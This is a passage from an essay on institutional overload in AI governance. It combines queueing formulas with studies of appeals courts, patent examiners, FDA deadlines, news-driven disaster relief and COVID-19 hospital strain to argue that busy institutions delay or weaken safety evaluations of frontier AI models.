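| 9.5 | 95% | 2 months |

A case takes 0.1 months of work on average, so at 9.5 arrivals a month it spends 1.9 of its two months waiting. In the last step of the table, arrivals rise by less than 6 percent and the delay doubles. The team can keep up with average demand in every row, but delays arise because random arrivals sometimes bunch together and the team can't save idle days from a quiet week for a busy one. An institution can therefore be late with its decisions well before average demand exceeds its capacity.

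In *Queueing Systems*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Odoni (2006) gives the example of a runway that can handle 48 aircraft an hour. A 1 percent increase in traffic lengthens the average wait by 2.9 percent when the runway is at 62.5 percent of capacity, and by 18.9 percent when it is at about 94 percent.

Most offices have several people working in parallel, which shortens waits a great deal at moderate loads but much less near the limit. Ten specialists who each close one case a month have the same total capacity as the team in the table, but a new case can start whenever one of them is free. Course notes from the Technion, an Israeli university, give the formula for such a team. At 5 arrivals a month almost no cases wait, but at 9.5 a case still waits about 1.7 months before anyone starts on it.

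*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), which models workplaces where people check the output of AI tools, defines capacity as the attention of scarce senior reviewers, not as headcount. By that measure, a developer with hundreds of safety staff could behave like a very small team if every release decision needs the same three executives.

These are long-run averages, and delays approach them slowly when a team is near full capacity. In the one-team model, the gap between the current average delay and its long-run value eventually shrinks by about two-thirds every 1 / (√μ − √λ)² months, which is about five weeks at 5 arrivals a month and 13 years at 9.5. At the higher rate, a team that starts with no backlog would need more than a decade of unchanged conditions to approach the two-month average, so the formula overstates the delay that a short emergency would cause.

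### Why clustered arrivals are worse

Crises that trigger one another don't arrive at random. The mathematician John Kingman published an approximation in 1961 that allows for other patterns of arrival:

*W* ≈ [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(*c*ₐ² + *c*ₛ²) / 2] × τ

Here *W* is the average wait before work on a case begins, ρ is the share of capacity in use (λ/μ), and τ is the average time a case takes once work starts. The ratio *c*ₐ measures how irregular the arrivals are. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by the average gap, so it is 0 if cases arrive at equal intervals, 1 if they arrive at random, and more than 1 if they come in clusters. The ratio *c*ₛ measures variation in the length of cases in the same way.

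For the team that closes 10 cases a month and receives 9, with *c*ₛ = 1, the average wait is about 0.45 months if arrivals are regular, 0.9 months if they are random, and 2.25 months if they are clustered with *c*ₐ = 2. Odoni's formula for the longest possible average wait under any pattern of independent gaps between arrivals puts the clustered figure at no more than 2.7 months. The causal links that polycrisis theorists describe could therefore make delays five times as long as under a steady flow, even if the number of crises stayed the same.

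Variation in case length also makes waits longer, because one very long case holds up everything behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo use this to show how AI assistance can slow an office down. An AI tool writes a quick draft, a person checks it, and some errors get through and come back later as extra work. Suppose a person needs 3 hours for each case without the tool. With the tool, checking takes 1 hour, but one case in five comes back and needs another 8. The average time per case falls to 2.6 hours. But if cases arrive at random, one every five hours on average, the average wait rises from 2.25 hours to about 3.5, because the occasional nine-hour case delays the ones behind it.

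When eight cases arrive every 25 hours, the result reverses. Without the tool, the office would be at 96 percent of capacity with a wait of 36 hours, and the tool would cut the wait to about 16 hours. AI assistance is most likely to help an office already close to its limit. But if two cases in five came back, each case would take 4.2 hours with the tool, which would make the delays worse.

### How long a burst lasts

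Kingman's formula treats each gap between arrivals as independent of the one before. In a real emergency one busy month often follows another, and it is simpler to count the cases month by month. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in fields where mistakes are very costly, does so with the equation

*Q*(next month) = max(0, *Q* + *A* − *K*)

where *Q* is the backlog, *A* the work that arrives during the month and *K* the most the reviewers can do in it. Suppose again that *K* is 10 cases. A wave of incidents brings 14 cases a month for three months, so the backlog grows to 4, then 8, then 12. Arrivals then drop to 8 a month. The team gains only two cases a month on the backlog and needs six more months to clear it, twice as long as the burst itself. Over the nine months the team receives 90 cases and closes 90, so a steady flow would have caused no backlog at all.

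Recovery time depends heavily on how many incidents arrive between bursts. At 9 a month the backlog would take twelve months to clear, and at 10 it would never clear. If faster AI progress raised the number of incidents in normal months as well as in bad ones, recovery from each burst would take longer.

A second burst can also begin before the team has cleared the first backlog. If three more months of 14 arrivals each started three months after the first burst ended, the team would begin the second burst with 6 old cases and end it with 18, which would take nine months to clear. The backlogs overlap even though the emergencies don't, which is another form of Kasirzadeh's incomplete recovery.

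*Flow-by-Flow* limits the hours of review in each period so that reviewers have time to do the work properly, but the backlog and the delay can then grow indefinitely. Without that limit, reviewers may work less carefully instead. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate that when a line is long, a reviewer who wants to minimise total cost should check fewer of the AI tool's drafts, and spend less time on those that still look risky enough to check, because each check makes everything else wait. An overloaded office can therefore have no backlog if its reviewers make more errors instead.

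### Urgent work and deliberate work

Institutions rarely take cases in order of arrival. They deal with emergencies first, and the formulas for this are simple enough to work through by hand. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, a set of lecture notes, considers a team that finishes the case in hand and then always takes the most urgent one waiting. Let ρ₁ be the share of the team's capacity that urgent work takes up, ρ₂ the share that deliberate work takes up, and *R* the average time a new arrival waits for the team to finish the case in hand. The average waits are

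urgent: *R* / (1 − ρ₁)

deliberate: *R* / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)]

Suppose urgent work takes 70 percent of the team's capacity and deliberate work takes 20 percent, and both kinds of case have the same average length, with the wide variation assumed before. Then *R* is 0.9 times the average case length. Urgent cases wait 3 case-lengths on average, and deliberate ones wait 30. If the team took all cases in order of arrival, the average wait would be 9 case-lengths.

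| Urgent share of capacity | Urgent wait | Deliberate wait | Wait if served in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 30 | 9 |
| 75% | 3.8 | 76 | 19 |
| 80% | 5 | No limit | No limit |

The deliberate share stays at 20 percent in each row, and waits are measured in average case-lengths. If a case takes one working day on average, raising urgent work from 70 to 75 percent lengthens the wait for urgent cases by less than a day, but the wait for deliberate cases grows from six weeks to about fifteen. Managers who track only how fast they respond to emergencies would hardly notice the change.

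Priority rules do much less harm when a team has spare time. In another worked example from the Technion, customers of a server running at 70 percent of capacity each wait 14 seconds without priorities. With priorities, the favoured customers wait 7 seconds and the others wait about 23.

Better scheduling can't shorten the wait for one class without lengthening it for another. Virtamo describes Leonard Kleinrock's theorem that the waits of all classes, each weighted by the share of capacity that class uses, add up to the same total whatever order the team chooses. In the example that total is 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 30 = 8.1, which equals 0.9 × 9. Odoni adds that once demand exceeds capacity, the most urgent classes still have finite waits, the next class receives whatever time remains, and every class below it receives none.

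### Why careful evaluation waits

Evaluating a frontier AI model means testing it for dangerous abilities and hidden objectives, then judging how far to trust the tests. Overloaded institutions are unusually likely to postpone this work, even if everyone involved behaves sensibly.

One reason to put off an evaluation is its length. Odoni proves that to keep the total harm from waiting as low as possible, a team should divide the harm done by a day's delay to each type of case by the number of days the work needs, and start with the type that scores highest. Suppose an incident takes one day to close and an evaluation takes 20. The evaluation should go first only if delaying it by a day does more than 20 times as much harm as delaying the incident by a day. If a day's delay is equally harmful for every case, the team should do the shortest jobs first.

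The harm from delaying an evaluation is also harder to see. A company whose computers an AI agent has broken into will call for help and can say how much it is losing each hour, while no one complains about a dangerous ability that hasn't been found yet. A manager who applied Odoni's rule perfectly but underestimated the harm from leaving a model unevaluated would postpone the evaluation every time.

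Urgent work can also interrupt an evaluation that has begun. In Virtamo's version of the model with interruptions, staff resume a case exactly where they stopped. If urgent work takes 70 percent of their time, an evaluation that needs 20 working days takes about 67 from start to finish. In practice the delay would probably be longer, since people who return to complicated test results need time to remember what they were doing.

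In these models, a job finished late is worth as much as one finished on time. But a safety review loses much of its value once the AI model is on sale, so a delay that would only annoy a bank customer could make the review pointless, as in the hypothetical week when White House staff read the test results too late.

A company can change this by refusing to release the model until the evaluation is complete. Every day of delay then costs revenue, so the evaluation gets priority. This rule keeps the company from skipping the review by accident, but it also gives the company a reason to hurry the reviewers. Governments and outside researchers can't hold up a release unless the law or the company lets them, so their evaluations are the most likely to wait.

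### Where the models mislead

The simple models assume that every case waits its turn until somebody deals with it. In reality officials drop cases, either on purpose, through triage, or because nobody gets round to them. Erlang had a formula for this too. Suppose a government has three senior officials who can each lead the response to one crisis, and a crisis that begins when all three are busy never gets a leader. With *c* leaders and an average of *m* crises in need of one, the share that goes without is

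(*m*ᶜ / *c*!) / (1 + *m* + *m*²/2! + … + *m*ᶜ/*c*!)

Six two-month crises a year (*m* = 1) would leave 6 percent without a leader, and twelve would leave 21 percent. The number neglected would rise from fewer than one a year to about five every two years. No backlog would form, so a count of pending cases would not reveal the neglect. Dropping cases does little damage if officials choose trivial ones, but the formula assumes that they drop whichever crises arrive when no leader is free.

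Small groups turn away an especially large share of demand. Adan and Resing describe a car park with 150 places and an average demand for 150, which turns away only 6 percent of drivers. Three officials with an average demand for three would turn away 35 percent of crises. Large pools do better because a few people in them are usually about to become free. This is a reason to use pooled reserve staff to remedy shortages of specialists.

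Institutions also learn, and near full capacity a small gain in speed can shorten delays a lot. If the team with 9.5 arrivals a month learned to close 11 cases instead of 10, the average time per case would fall from 2 months to about 0.7. Tiredness can have a large effect in the other direction, since a drop to 9.6 cases a month would raise the long-run average to 10 months. Claims that crises build capacity and claims that they exhaust it can both depend on changes in speed too small for most offices to measure.

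Institutions also borrow staff. In the burst example, enough extra people to close four more cases a month for three months would have prevented the backlog. A formula with a fixed number of staff leaves out transfers like the one Anthropic made to its safety work. Borrowing works less well when crises overlap, because the office that would lend staff needs them too, and experienced staff must spend time training the newcomers.

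The assumption of a constant speed can also make the models too optimistic. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) models how an organisation copes with a stream of interruptions, each of which it already knows how to handle. It assumes that moderate stress improves performance and severe stress damages it. As unresolved interruptions accumulate, the organisation can lose its ability to recover by itself, and each new interruption then makes it worse at handling the rest. One of the paper's cases is the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Before the collision, a series of minor disruptions, none very unusual, had absorbed the attention of the KLM crew.

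A small change to the burst example gives the same behaviour. Suppose the team's speed falls from 10 cases a month to 7 whenever more than 15 are waiting. If the burst lasts three months, at 14 arrivals a month, the backlog reaches 12 and the team recovers as before. If it lasts four months, the backlog reaches 16. The team then closes only 7 cases a month while 8 arrive, so the backlog keeps growing after the burst ends.

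Rudolph and Repenning built their model from existing accounts of disasters, including Tenerife, so those disasters can't serve as independent tests of it. Their model also leaves out novel interruptions, for which an organisation has no suitable response ready. Many AI incidents are likely to be novel in this way, at least the first time they happen.

Finally, the formulas measure capacity in hours, but more hours can't resolve every case. Suppose one case in ten requires a power the office doesn't have, such as the power to stop a training run. If five cases arrive each month, six will be stuck after a year, even though the staff are idle half the time. In a single month's figures, this backlog would look like one caused by overload, but it would remain until somebody changed the law, even if fewer cases arrived.

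## Statistical studies: decisions made by overloaded institutions

Queueing models can calculate how long work waits, but not whether officials make worse decisions when overloaded. Comparing busy offices with quiet ones doesn't settle this, because busy offices often receive different kinds of cases. If a court's caseload grows because people bring more weak appeals, its judges will reject a larger share even if they read each one as carefully as before. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which the workload or the time available changed for reasons unrelated to the cases.

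### Appeals courts and the immigration surge

In the United States, someone who loses a civil lawsuit in a federal district court can appeal to a regional appeals court, or circuit. Circuits must act on every appeal they receive. Judges John Gibbons and Richard Posner had suggested that busy circuits correct fewer of the lower courts' mistakes, and *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang 2011) tested this idea using an unintended effect of immigration policy.

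In February 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals, an office in his department that hears appeals against deportation. The board began to let single members decide most cases, often without giving reasons, and doubled its output. This moved work to the federal courts, because the people the board ruled against appealed there in much greater numbers. About three-quarters of these cases had begun in the territory of two circuits, the Second (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) and the Ninth (California and other western states). Their caseloads rose by more than 40 percent, while the other circuits saw little change. The courts had no say in the policy, and nobody at the board seems to have foreseen its effect on them.

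Huang ignored the immigration cases and studied civil ones, such as contract, discrimination and copyright disputes. He counted how often each circuit overturned at least part of a district judge's ruling. His data cover 11 circuits over 32 quarters, from late 1997 to late 2005, and in outline his method is

effect = (change in the flooded circuits) − (change in the other circuits).

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed rates in every circuit, such as a change in national law. Three years into the surge, the reversal rate was 3.8 percentage points lower in the Second Circuit and 3.9 points lower in the Ninth than it would otherwise have been. The rates had averaged about 10 and 13 percent before the surge, so the surge eliminated roughly a third of reversals. In every thousand civil appeals, about 40 people who would have won something lost because of unrelated immigration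 cases.

This is the most direct evidence that load in one area can change decisions in another. Huang still found a drop of 3.6 to 6.7 points in private disputes where everyone had a lawyer, so neither overstretched government lawyers nor people representing themselves can account for the result. The effect also grew over time and appeared in the western states, whereas an effect caused by the September 11 attacks disrupting the New York court should have faded.

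An earlier crisis in the Second Circuit gave Huang another test. Judges left between 1996 and 1998, and the Senate, hostile to President Clinton's nominees, did not replace them. By spring 1998 five of the 13 seats were empty. Reversals fell, then rebounded after the Senate filled four of the seats later that year. If retired and visiting judges did not help, even four vacancies would raise the load on each remaining judge by 44 percent, about the size of the later surge. A shift in the judges' politics can't explain the fall and the rebound, because the departures and the new appointments both increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents.

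The episode also makes it harder to choose between overload and lack of will as explanations. The appeals court was overloaded because senators did not want to confirm judges. A researcher who studied only the court or only the Senate would find just one of the two causes.

The main weakness is that only two circuits received the flood. Standard statistical tests tend to understate uncertainty when so few groups are affected, and the vacancy crisis happened in one of those two courts. Huang warns against applying his estimate to other surges, because cases differ in difficulty and courts may cope well up to a tipping point. His data don't identify individual judges, so he can't tell whether they read less, relied more on staff or put off the hard cases.

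### Whether fewer reversals mean worse decisions

A lower reversal rate doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. Posner later seemed to change his mind. In 2006 he wrote that the appeals courts had absorbed their extra cases "relatively painlessly", by hearing fewer oral arguments and publishing fewer opinions, and that he had no impression that quality had fallen. Huang also offers a defence of the busy judges. An appeals court's main advantage over a trial judge is more time to reflect, so a court that loses this time may do better to trust the trial judge. Forcing it to overturn more rulings could introduce errors.

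If this defence is right, the judges did the best they could with the time they had, but they would still have left in place some mistakes that a less busy court would have corrected. That is enough for the overload hypothesis, which concerns what institutions lose when they are overloaded, not whether their staff behave sensibly.

The loss was also hard to see. The courts kept citing the same rules about how closely to review a ruling, and people filed civil appeals at much the same rate as before. The Supreme Court looks for disagreements between circuits in the wording of their opinions, so it would be unlikely to notice if two courts stated the same rule but applied it with different care. Huang calls such differences "silent splits". The equivalent at an AI company would be a safety committee that applied the same written threshold less strictly in a busy month. Outsiders reading its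 documents would have no reason to suspect a change.

The Second Circuit did adapt in October 2005, when it began to decide most immigration appeals without oral argument, ending its tradition of offering argument in nearly every case. So crises can build capacity, but this change came more than three years after the surge began. Huang's data end just before the change, so they can't show whether the court's scrutiny of civil cases recovered.

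Slow growth in the workload gets less attention than a surge. When Huang wrote, Congress had created no new appeals judgeships since 1990, although the number of appeals had risen by nearly half. Legislators can overload an institution without any emergency by giving it new duties but no new staff. This could happen to an AI regulator that had to enforce each new law with the staff it was given for the first.

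### Patent examiners with less time per case

Huang could not observe how much time judges spent on each case. The US Patent Office records how much time examiners are allotted for each application, and *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) uses those records to measure what happens when the same examiner has less time.

A patent examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, including reading it, searching for earlier inventions, writing to the applicant and answering their arguments. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't state a proper reason to reject it must grant it. Finding a reason takes time, particularly if the examiner has to combine several earlier documents to show that the invention would have been obvious to an expert. Examiners with too little time should therefore grant too many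 patents, rather than make random errors in both directions.

Each promotion up the civil service pay scale, from GS-7 to GS-14, cuts the hours allowed per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent. The table shows the hours allowed for an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the rise in the share of all applications granted.

| Pay grade | Hours for an AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Rise after allowing for experience |
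|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that halving the time examiners have to review a patent application raises the grant rate by 10 to 19 percentage points. They studied more than a million applications decided by about 9,000 examiners between 2001 and 2012, of which 68 percent were granted. They compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, so the results don't simply reflect differences between examiners who are promoted and those who aren't. Senior examiners are also unlikely to receive easier applications, because supervisors generally assign applications within a technical field at random.

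Frakes and Wasserman's evidence suggests that the extra patents were worse ones, not that senior examiners had become better at recognising good inventions. They looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. As examiners moved to grades with less time per application, the patents they granted were less likely to win approval abroad. Senior examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness.

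Promotion does more than shorten an examiner's time allowance. Examiners at GS-14 can approve patents without a colleague's signature, so weaker supervision could also raise the grant rate. But most of the rise in the table, 14.8 of the 18.6 points, came before examiners gained any power to sign alone. After adjusting for experience, 6.6 of the 10.3 points came before then.

Another objection is that granting more applications may lead to promotion, rather than the reverse. Examiners win promotion partly by meeting their workload targets, so someone who has begun to clear applications quickly by granting more of them may be promoted sooner. Comparing each examiner with themselves over time doesn't remove this problem, because the habit changes too. But Frakes and Wasserman found that grant rates jumped at the time of promotion, and a gradual change of habit would be less likely to produce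 a jump.

Experience had a separate effect. At a given grade, examiners granted patents at a higher rate in their second to fifth years than as newcomers. The rate then fell, and after 14 years it was back at the newcomers' level. If lower grant rates reflect closer scrutiny, examiners learn to do more with the time they have, but only over many years. An AI company that moves engineers into safety review for a few months can't expect the same improvement.

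The study examines a permanent shortage of time, so it can't show what a sudden burst of work would do. It is useful for the overload hypothesis because it isolates the effect of time per case. It also shows that people don't always adapt to a shortage, even a predictable one that lasts for years. The Patent Office left most of its time allowances unchanged from 1976 until 2010, when it added two hours per application.

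### Drug approvals near a deadline

Congress can leave a regulator too little time by setting a deadline, as the Patent Office does to its examiners by setting a quota. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University and two colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of such deadlines at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine. They reported that drugs the agency approved shortly before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later.

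The FDA objected that its own records of approval times differed from Carpenter's. Its head of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, denied that deadlines affected safety and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter then admitted mistakes in his original figures but said the FDA's records also had errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected results for 1993 to 2005. The 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a 15 percent chance of a severe safety problem, such as one requiring the FDA's strongest warning label, compared with 5 percent for other drugs.

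Fifteen percent of 88 is about 13 drugs. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 24 percent, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. The dispute over records also matters more in a study this small, because changing a handful of approval dates could noticeably alter the result.

Selection is the more serious weakness. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, while a drug with worrying trial results is more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches. Those drugs would have more safety problems even if the reviewers never hurried. A fairer test would compare drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved just after it, because both groups took about as long to review.

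If Carpenter is right, a deadline shortens waits but makes checking less careful, as in the queueing models. A legal deadline for evaluating frontier AI models would involve the same trade-off unless the evaluators also received enough staff to meet it.

### Disasters that compete with other news

Busy judges and patent examiners lacked time. Officials may also fail to act because nobody is pressing them to, and events can use up the public's attention without giving officials any extra work.

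In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and American television covered the shooting but not the storm. The US government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, a storm in India had killed 250 people and also affected 40,000. There was less other news at the time, and American television covered the storm. Two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released government aid.

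*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examines 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The main American television networks covered about 10 percent of them, and the U.S. Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance provided relief for 19 percent.

Severe disasters attract both news coverage and aid, so comparing disasters that made the news with those that did not would reveal little about whether coverage itself increases aid. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used two measures of competing news, which could keep disasters off television without affecting how much help the victims needed. One was the Olympic Games, which fill the news on dates fixed years in advance. The other was the number of minutes each evening's broadcasts gave to their top three stories. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted the former football star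 O. J. Simpson of murder, the top three stories took up an average of 16 and a half minutes, and NBC's half-hour programme covered nothing else.

The method, which statisticians call instrumental variables, works by division:

effect of coverage on relief = (change in relief when other news is heavy) / (change in coverage when other news is heavy).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Olympics cut a disaster's chance of news coverage by 5 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. Coverage would then raise the chance of relief by 3/5, or 60 percentage points, for disasters whose coverage depends on whether the Olympics are on.

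Eisensee and Strömberg found that officials were less likely to declare disasters during the Olympics and at other times of heavy news, even after allowing for the numbers killed and affected. They estimate that news coverage has a large effect on relief. Coverage also depends on the kind of disaster, and a drought has to kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of appearing on television as a volcano that kills one.

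The ambassador's first decision involved only a small sum, at most $25,000 until 2002, but further aid could depend on it. One of the largest American food aid programmes cannot release some of its help without a disaster declaration, and in 2002 other agencies spent four dollars for every dollar from the disaster office. If officials neglect a small decision, larger ones may therefore never be considered.

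The calculation assumes that the Olympics affect relief only through the news. If the Games also distracted officials directly, the method would wrongly count the effect of that distraction as an effect of television news. Either route would count as interference between unrelated events under the overload hypothesis, but the two would call for different remedies. Extra staff could help distracted officials but would do little for officials who act only when voters are watching, because their problem is a lack of will. Eisensee and Strömberg can't say which mechanism connects news to relief. Voters may lobby their representatives, politicians may want good publicity, or officials may take coverage as a sign that the public cares.

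Only 448 of the disasters in the study struck close enough to an Olympics to be affected by it. Officials probably helped the victims of the worst disasters whatever was on television, so the findings apply best to borderline cases. Eisensee and Strömberg left out 11 September 2001, when the networks abandoned their normal schedules, so we can't tell from their results how the most extreme days affect other decisions.

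The news bias towards sudden events has persisted since 2002. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that foreign coverage of disasters still favours earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme heat. A gradual rise in the dangerous abilities of AI models is more like a drought than an earthquake, and may not get the attention it deserves until there is a visible accident.

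### Choosing a distracted moment

A crowded news day can also help people avoid scrutiny. *Attack When the World Is Not Watching* (Durante and Zhuravskaya, 2018) compared daily records of attacks in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict with the content of American television news to test whether governments time unpopular actions for such days. Israeli attacks were more likely when important events were about to dominate the next day's U.S. news.

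The details make coincidence unlikely. The pattern held only for events that planners could have predicted, and it applied to attacks that risked civilian casualties and were not urgent. An earlier version of *Attack When the World Is Not Watching* found the pattern only for attacks with heavy weapons. Durante and Zhuravskaya found no such timing in Palestinian attacks. A FREE Policy Brief (2017) on the research quotes a military speaker who describes scheduling helicopter operations "for after dark so they cannot be photographed easily".

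This evidence is about timing, and it can't show that the attacks would never have happened without the distraction. It also comes from one conflict, in which foreign opinion matters more than usual to one side. It isn't evidence that the attacking government was overloaded, since that government was organised enough to plan around another country's news.

Overload among observers can change the behaviour of the people they observe. An AI company with embarrassing test results could publish them on the day of an election, when reporters and regulators would have less time to read them. A company can't plan around a surprise emergency before it begins, but an emergency that lasts for weeks becomes predictable after the first few days. If companies behaved like this, safety decisions and other crises would coincide more often than they would by chance. Researchers could check this by comparing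 the dates of model releases and incident disclosures with a measure of how busy the news was expected to be.

### Money spent on an earlier crisis

An earlier emergency can also use up money. Economists use the term "policy space" for a government's room to cut interest rates or borrow when a shock arrives. A central bank can cut its interest rate several times in a recession if the rate starts at 5 percent, but it has little room to cut if the rate is already near zero. A government that has just borrowed heavily may have to pay higher interest when it needs to borrow again.

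If two countries suffer the same wave of AI layoffs and one has spent the previous two years borrowing to rescue its banks, that country has less room to pay for retraining or income support, even if the rescue worked and its officials are no longer busy.

This effect is hard to measure because countries don't gain or lose policy space at random. A government may have large debts because its economy was already growing slowly or its politicians could not agree on taxes, and either problem could also hold back its recovery. The best study would compare countries that lost policy space for a reason unrelated to how well they were run, such as an earthquake, with similar countries that did not.

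Little policy space would prolong the economic emergency, and so keep the senior people who also make decisions about frontier models busy for longer. It would not directly delay those decisions, which cost a government almost nothing to make.

### From thousands of decisions to a few

Judges, patent examiners and disaster officials make the same kind of decision thousands of times, which is what allows researchers to find small changes in how they decide. An AI company might make ten major release decisions a year. Suppose that overload lowered the share of models it held back from 13 percent to 9, about the size of the change that Huang found in the Ninth Circuit. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher would need roughly

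*n* = 7.84 × (0.13 × 0.87 + 0.09 × 0.91) / (0.13 − 0.09)² ≈ 950

decisions from busy periods, and as many from quiet ones. At ten a year, this would take 190 years. Statistics on outcomes will therefore never settle whether overload affects release decisions at a single company. Records of how long reviewers spent on each model, and which tests they skipped, could reveal a problem much sooner.

People may also protect their most important decisions from overload. Many circuits give criminal appeals priority on the calendar, and Huang says that his findings may have little bearing on them. If the courts gave civil appeals less scrutiny so that they could keep reviewing criminal ones carefully, they handled the surge better than the reversal rates suggest. Leaders could protect decisions about a frontier model in the same way if they treated them as their most important. This would be difficult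 because, as the priority calculation showed, a safety review is seldom urgent until it is too late.

Overloaded institutions probably err toward whichever answer takes the least work. A busy appeals court lets the earlier ruling stand, a hurried patent examiner grants the application, and an ambassador with no one pressing for action does nothing. Each of these is the outcome unless someone makes the case against it. Overload would therefore favour release where a company may release a model unless someone objects, and delay where reviewers must approve the release first. The FDA's record is a reason not to rely on an approval rule alone. Companies can't sell a drug in the US without the agency's approval, yet if Carpenter is right, a deadline was enough to make hurried reviewers say yes.

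## Case history: the COVID-19 pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best-measured recent case of saturation. Hospitals counted beds, patients and deaths every day, and their loads varied enough for researchers to compare crowded hospitals with quiet ones treating the same disease. The pandemic also tested contact tracers, ministers and drug regulators, some of whom did well.

### Crowded hospitals

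*Association Between Caseload Surge and COVID-19 Survival in 558 U.S. Hospitals* (Kadri, Sun and colleagues, 2021) examined 144,116 patients admitted between March and August 2020. For each hospital and month, it calculated a surge index, the number of COVID-19 patients, weighted by how ill they were, relative to the hospital's pre-pandemic beds. It then compared patients' odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) in busier and quieter hospital-months, adjusting for differences between the patients.

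| Rank of the hospital-month on the surge index | Odds of death compared with the quieter half | Risk for a patient who would face 15% in the quieter half |
|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 1.00 | 15% |
| 50th to 75th percentile | 1.11 | 16% |
| 75th to 90th | 1.24 | 18% |
| 90th to 95th | 1.42 | 20% |
| 95th to 99th | 1.59 | 22% |
| Above the 99th | 2.00 | 26% |

The last column converts the odds into risks for illustration. Patients were already worse off in the band just above the middle, so the results don't show a safe zone followed by a sudden collapse. This fits the queueing models, in which delays grow well before capacity runs out.

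Of the patients, 54 percent were in the busiest tenth of hospital-months, so a typical patient was in a crowded hospital even though a typical hospital was fairly quiet in a typical month. An institution's average load can therefore seem manageable even when most of its cases arrive at its busiest times.

Kadri and colleagues estimate that 5,868 of the 25,344 deaths, or 23 percent, were potentially attributable to the strain (95 percent confidence interval 3,584 to 8,171). They warn that unmeasured differences between patients may explain part of the effect. *Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates*, a study of more than 7,000 American patients, lends some support to this concern, since its records suggest that people were sicker when they first sought care during the winter surge. On the other hand, a count of hospital deaths leaves out anyone who died at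 home because the wards were full.

Studies elsewhere found similar results. Bravata, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates*, found that the risk of death in the intensive care units of US veterans' hospitals was nearly twice as high when demand peaked. In France, mortality was higher in regions where COVID-19 patients filled at least 75 percent of intensive care beds for more than ten days, according to *Case fatality inequalities of critically ill COVID-19 patients*. French patients also did worse in hospitals with less intensive care experience before the pandemic, which suggests that extra beds can't fully make up for a lack of experienced staff.

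ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave may have resulted* (2024) describes a study of 620 US hospitals between July and November 2021. The study attributed about 7,375 deaths to strain and found no sign that large hospitals with several intensive care units were better protected than small ones with one. The queueing formulas suggest that large pools of beds and staff should cope better at the same relative load. Large hospitals may have lost this advantage because they took in the sickest patients from elsewhere, or because each nurse still had too many patients to watch.

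### How steep the curve is

*Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021) estimated the national toll. It appeared in a journal of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but the researchers worked for the federal cybersecurity agency, which had a COVID-19 task force because hospitals are critical infrastructure. The same agency would have to deal with the AI agent's breach in the invented week.

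One study compared the share of intensive care beds in use with excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the expected number. Its model predicted about 12,000 excess deaths two weeks after the share reached 75 percent nationwide, and 80,000 if it exceeded 100 percent.

Models of this type usually make deaths grow exponentially with occupancy:

deaths = *A* × e^(5.69*u*)

where *u* is the share of beds in use (0.75 means 75 percent), 5.69 is the coefficient that French and colleagues report, and *A* is a constant. Each rise of ten percentage points then multiplies the deaths by about 1.8. Starting from 12,000 at 75 percent, the formula gives about 21,000 at 85 percent, 50,000 at 100 percent and 80,000 at about 108 percent.

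French and colleagues say the curve shows harm increasing exponentially as the system becomes more stressed. But an exponential formula always produces a steepening curve if deaths rise with occupancy at all, so the shape is partly an assumption. The estimate also mixes the effects of overload with those of the virus. A wave of infections fills beds and then kills people two weeks later, even if every patient receives excellent care. French and colleagues acknowledge that full beds are a marker of wider problems, such as cancelled services and people's reluctance to seek care, rather than a direct cause of the deaths. Kadri's method is better suited to measuring overload because it tests whether similar patients were more likely to die in busier hospitals.

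### Patients with other illnesses

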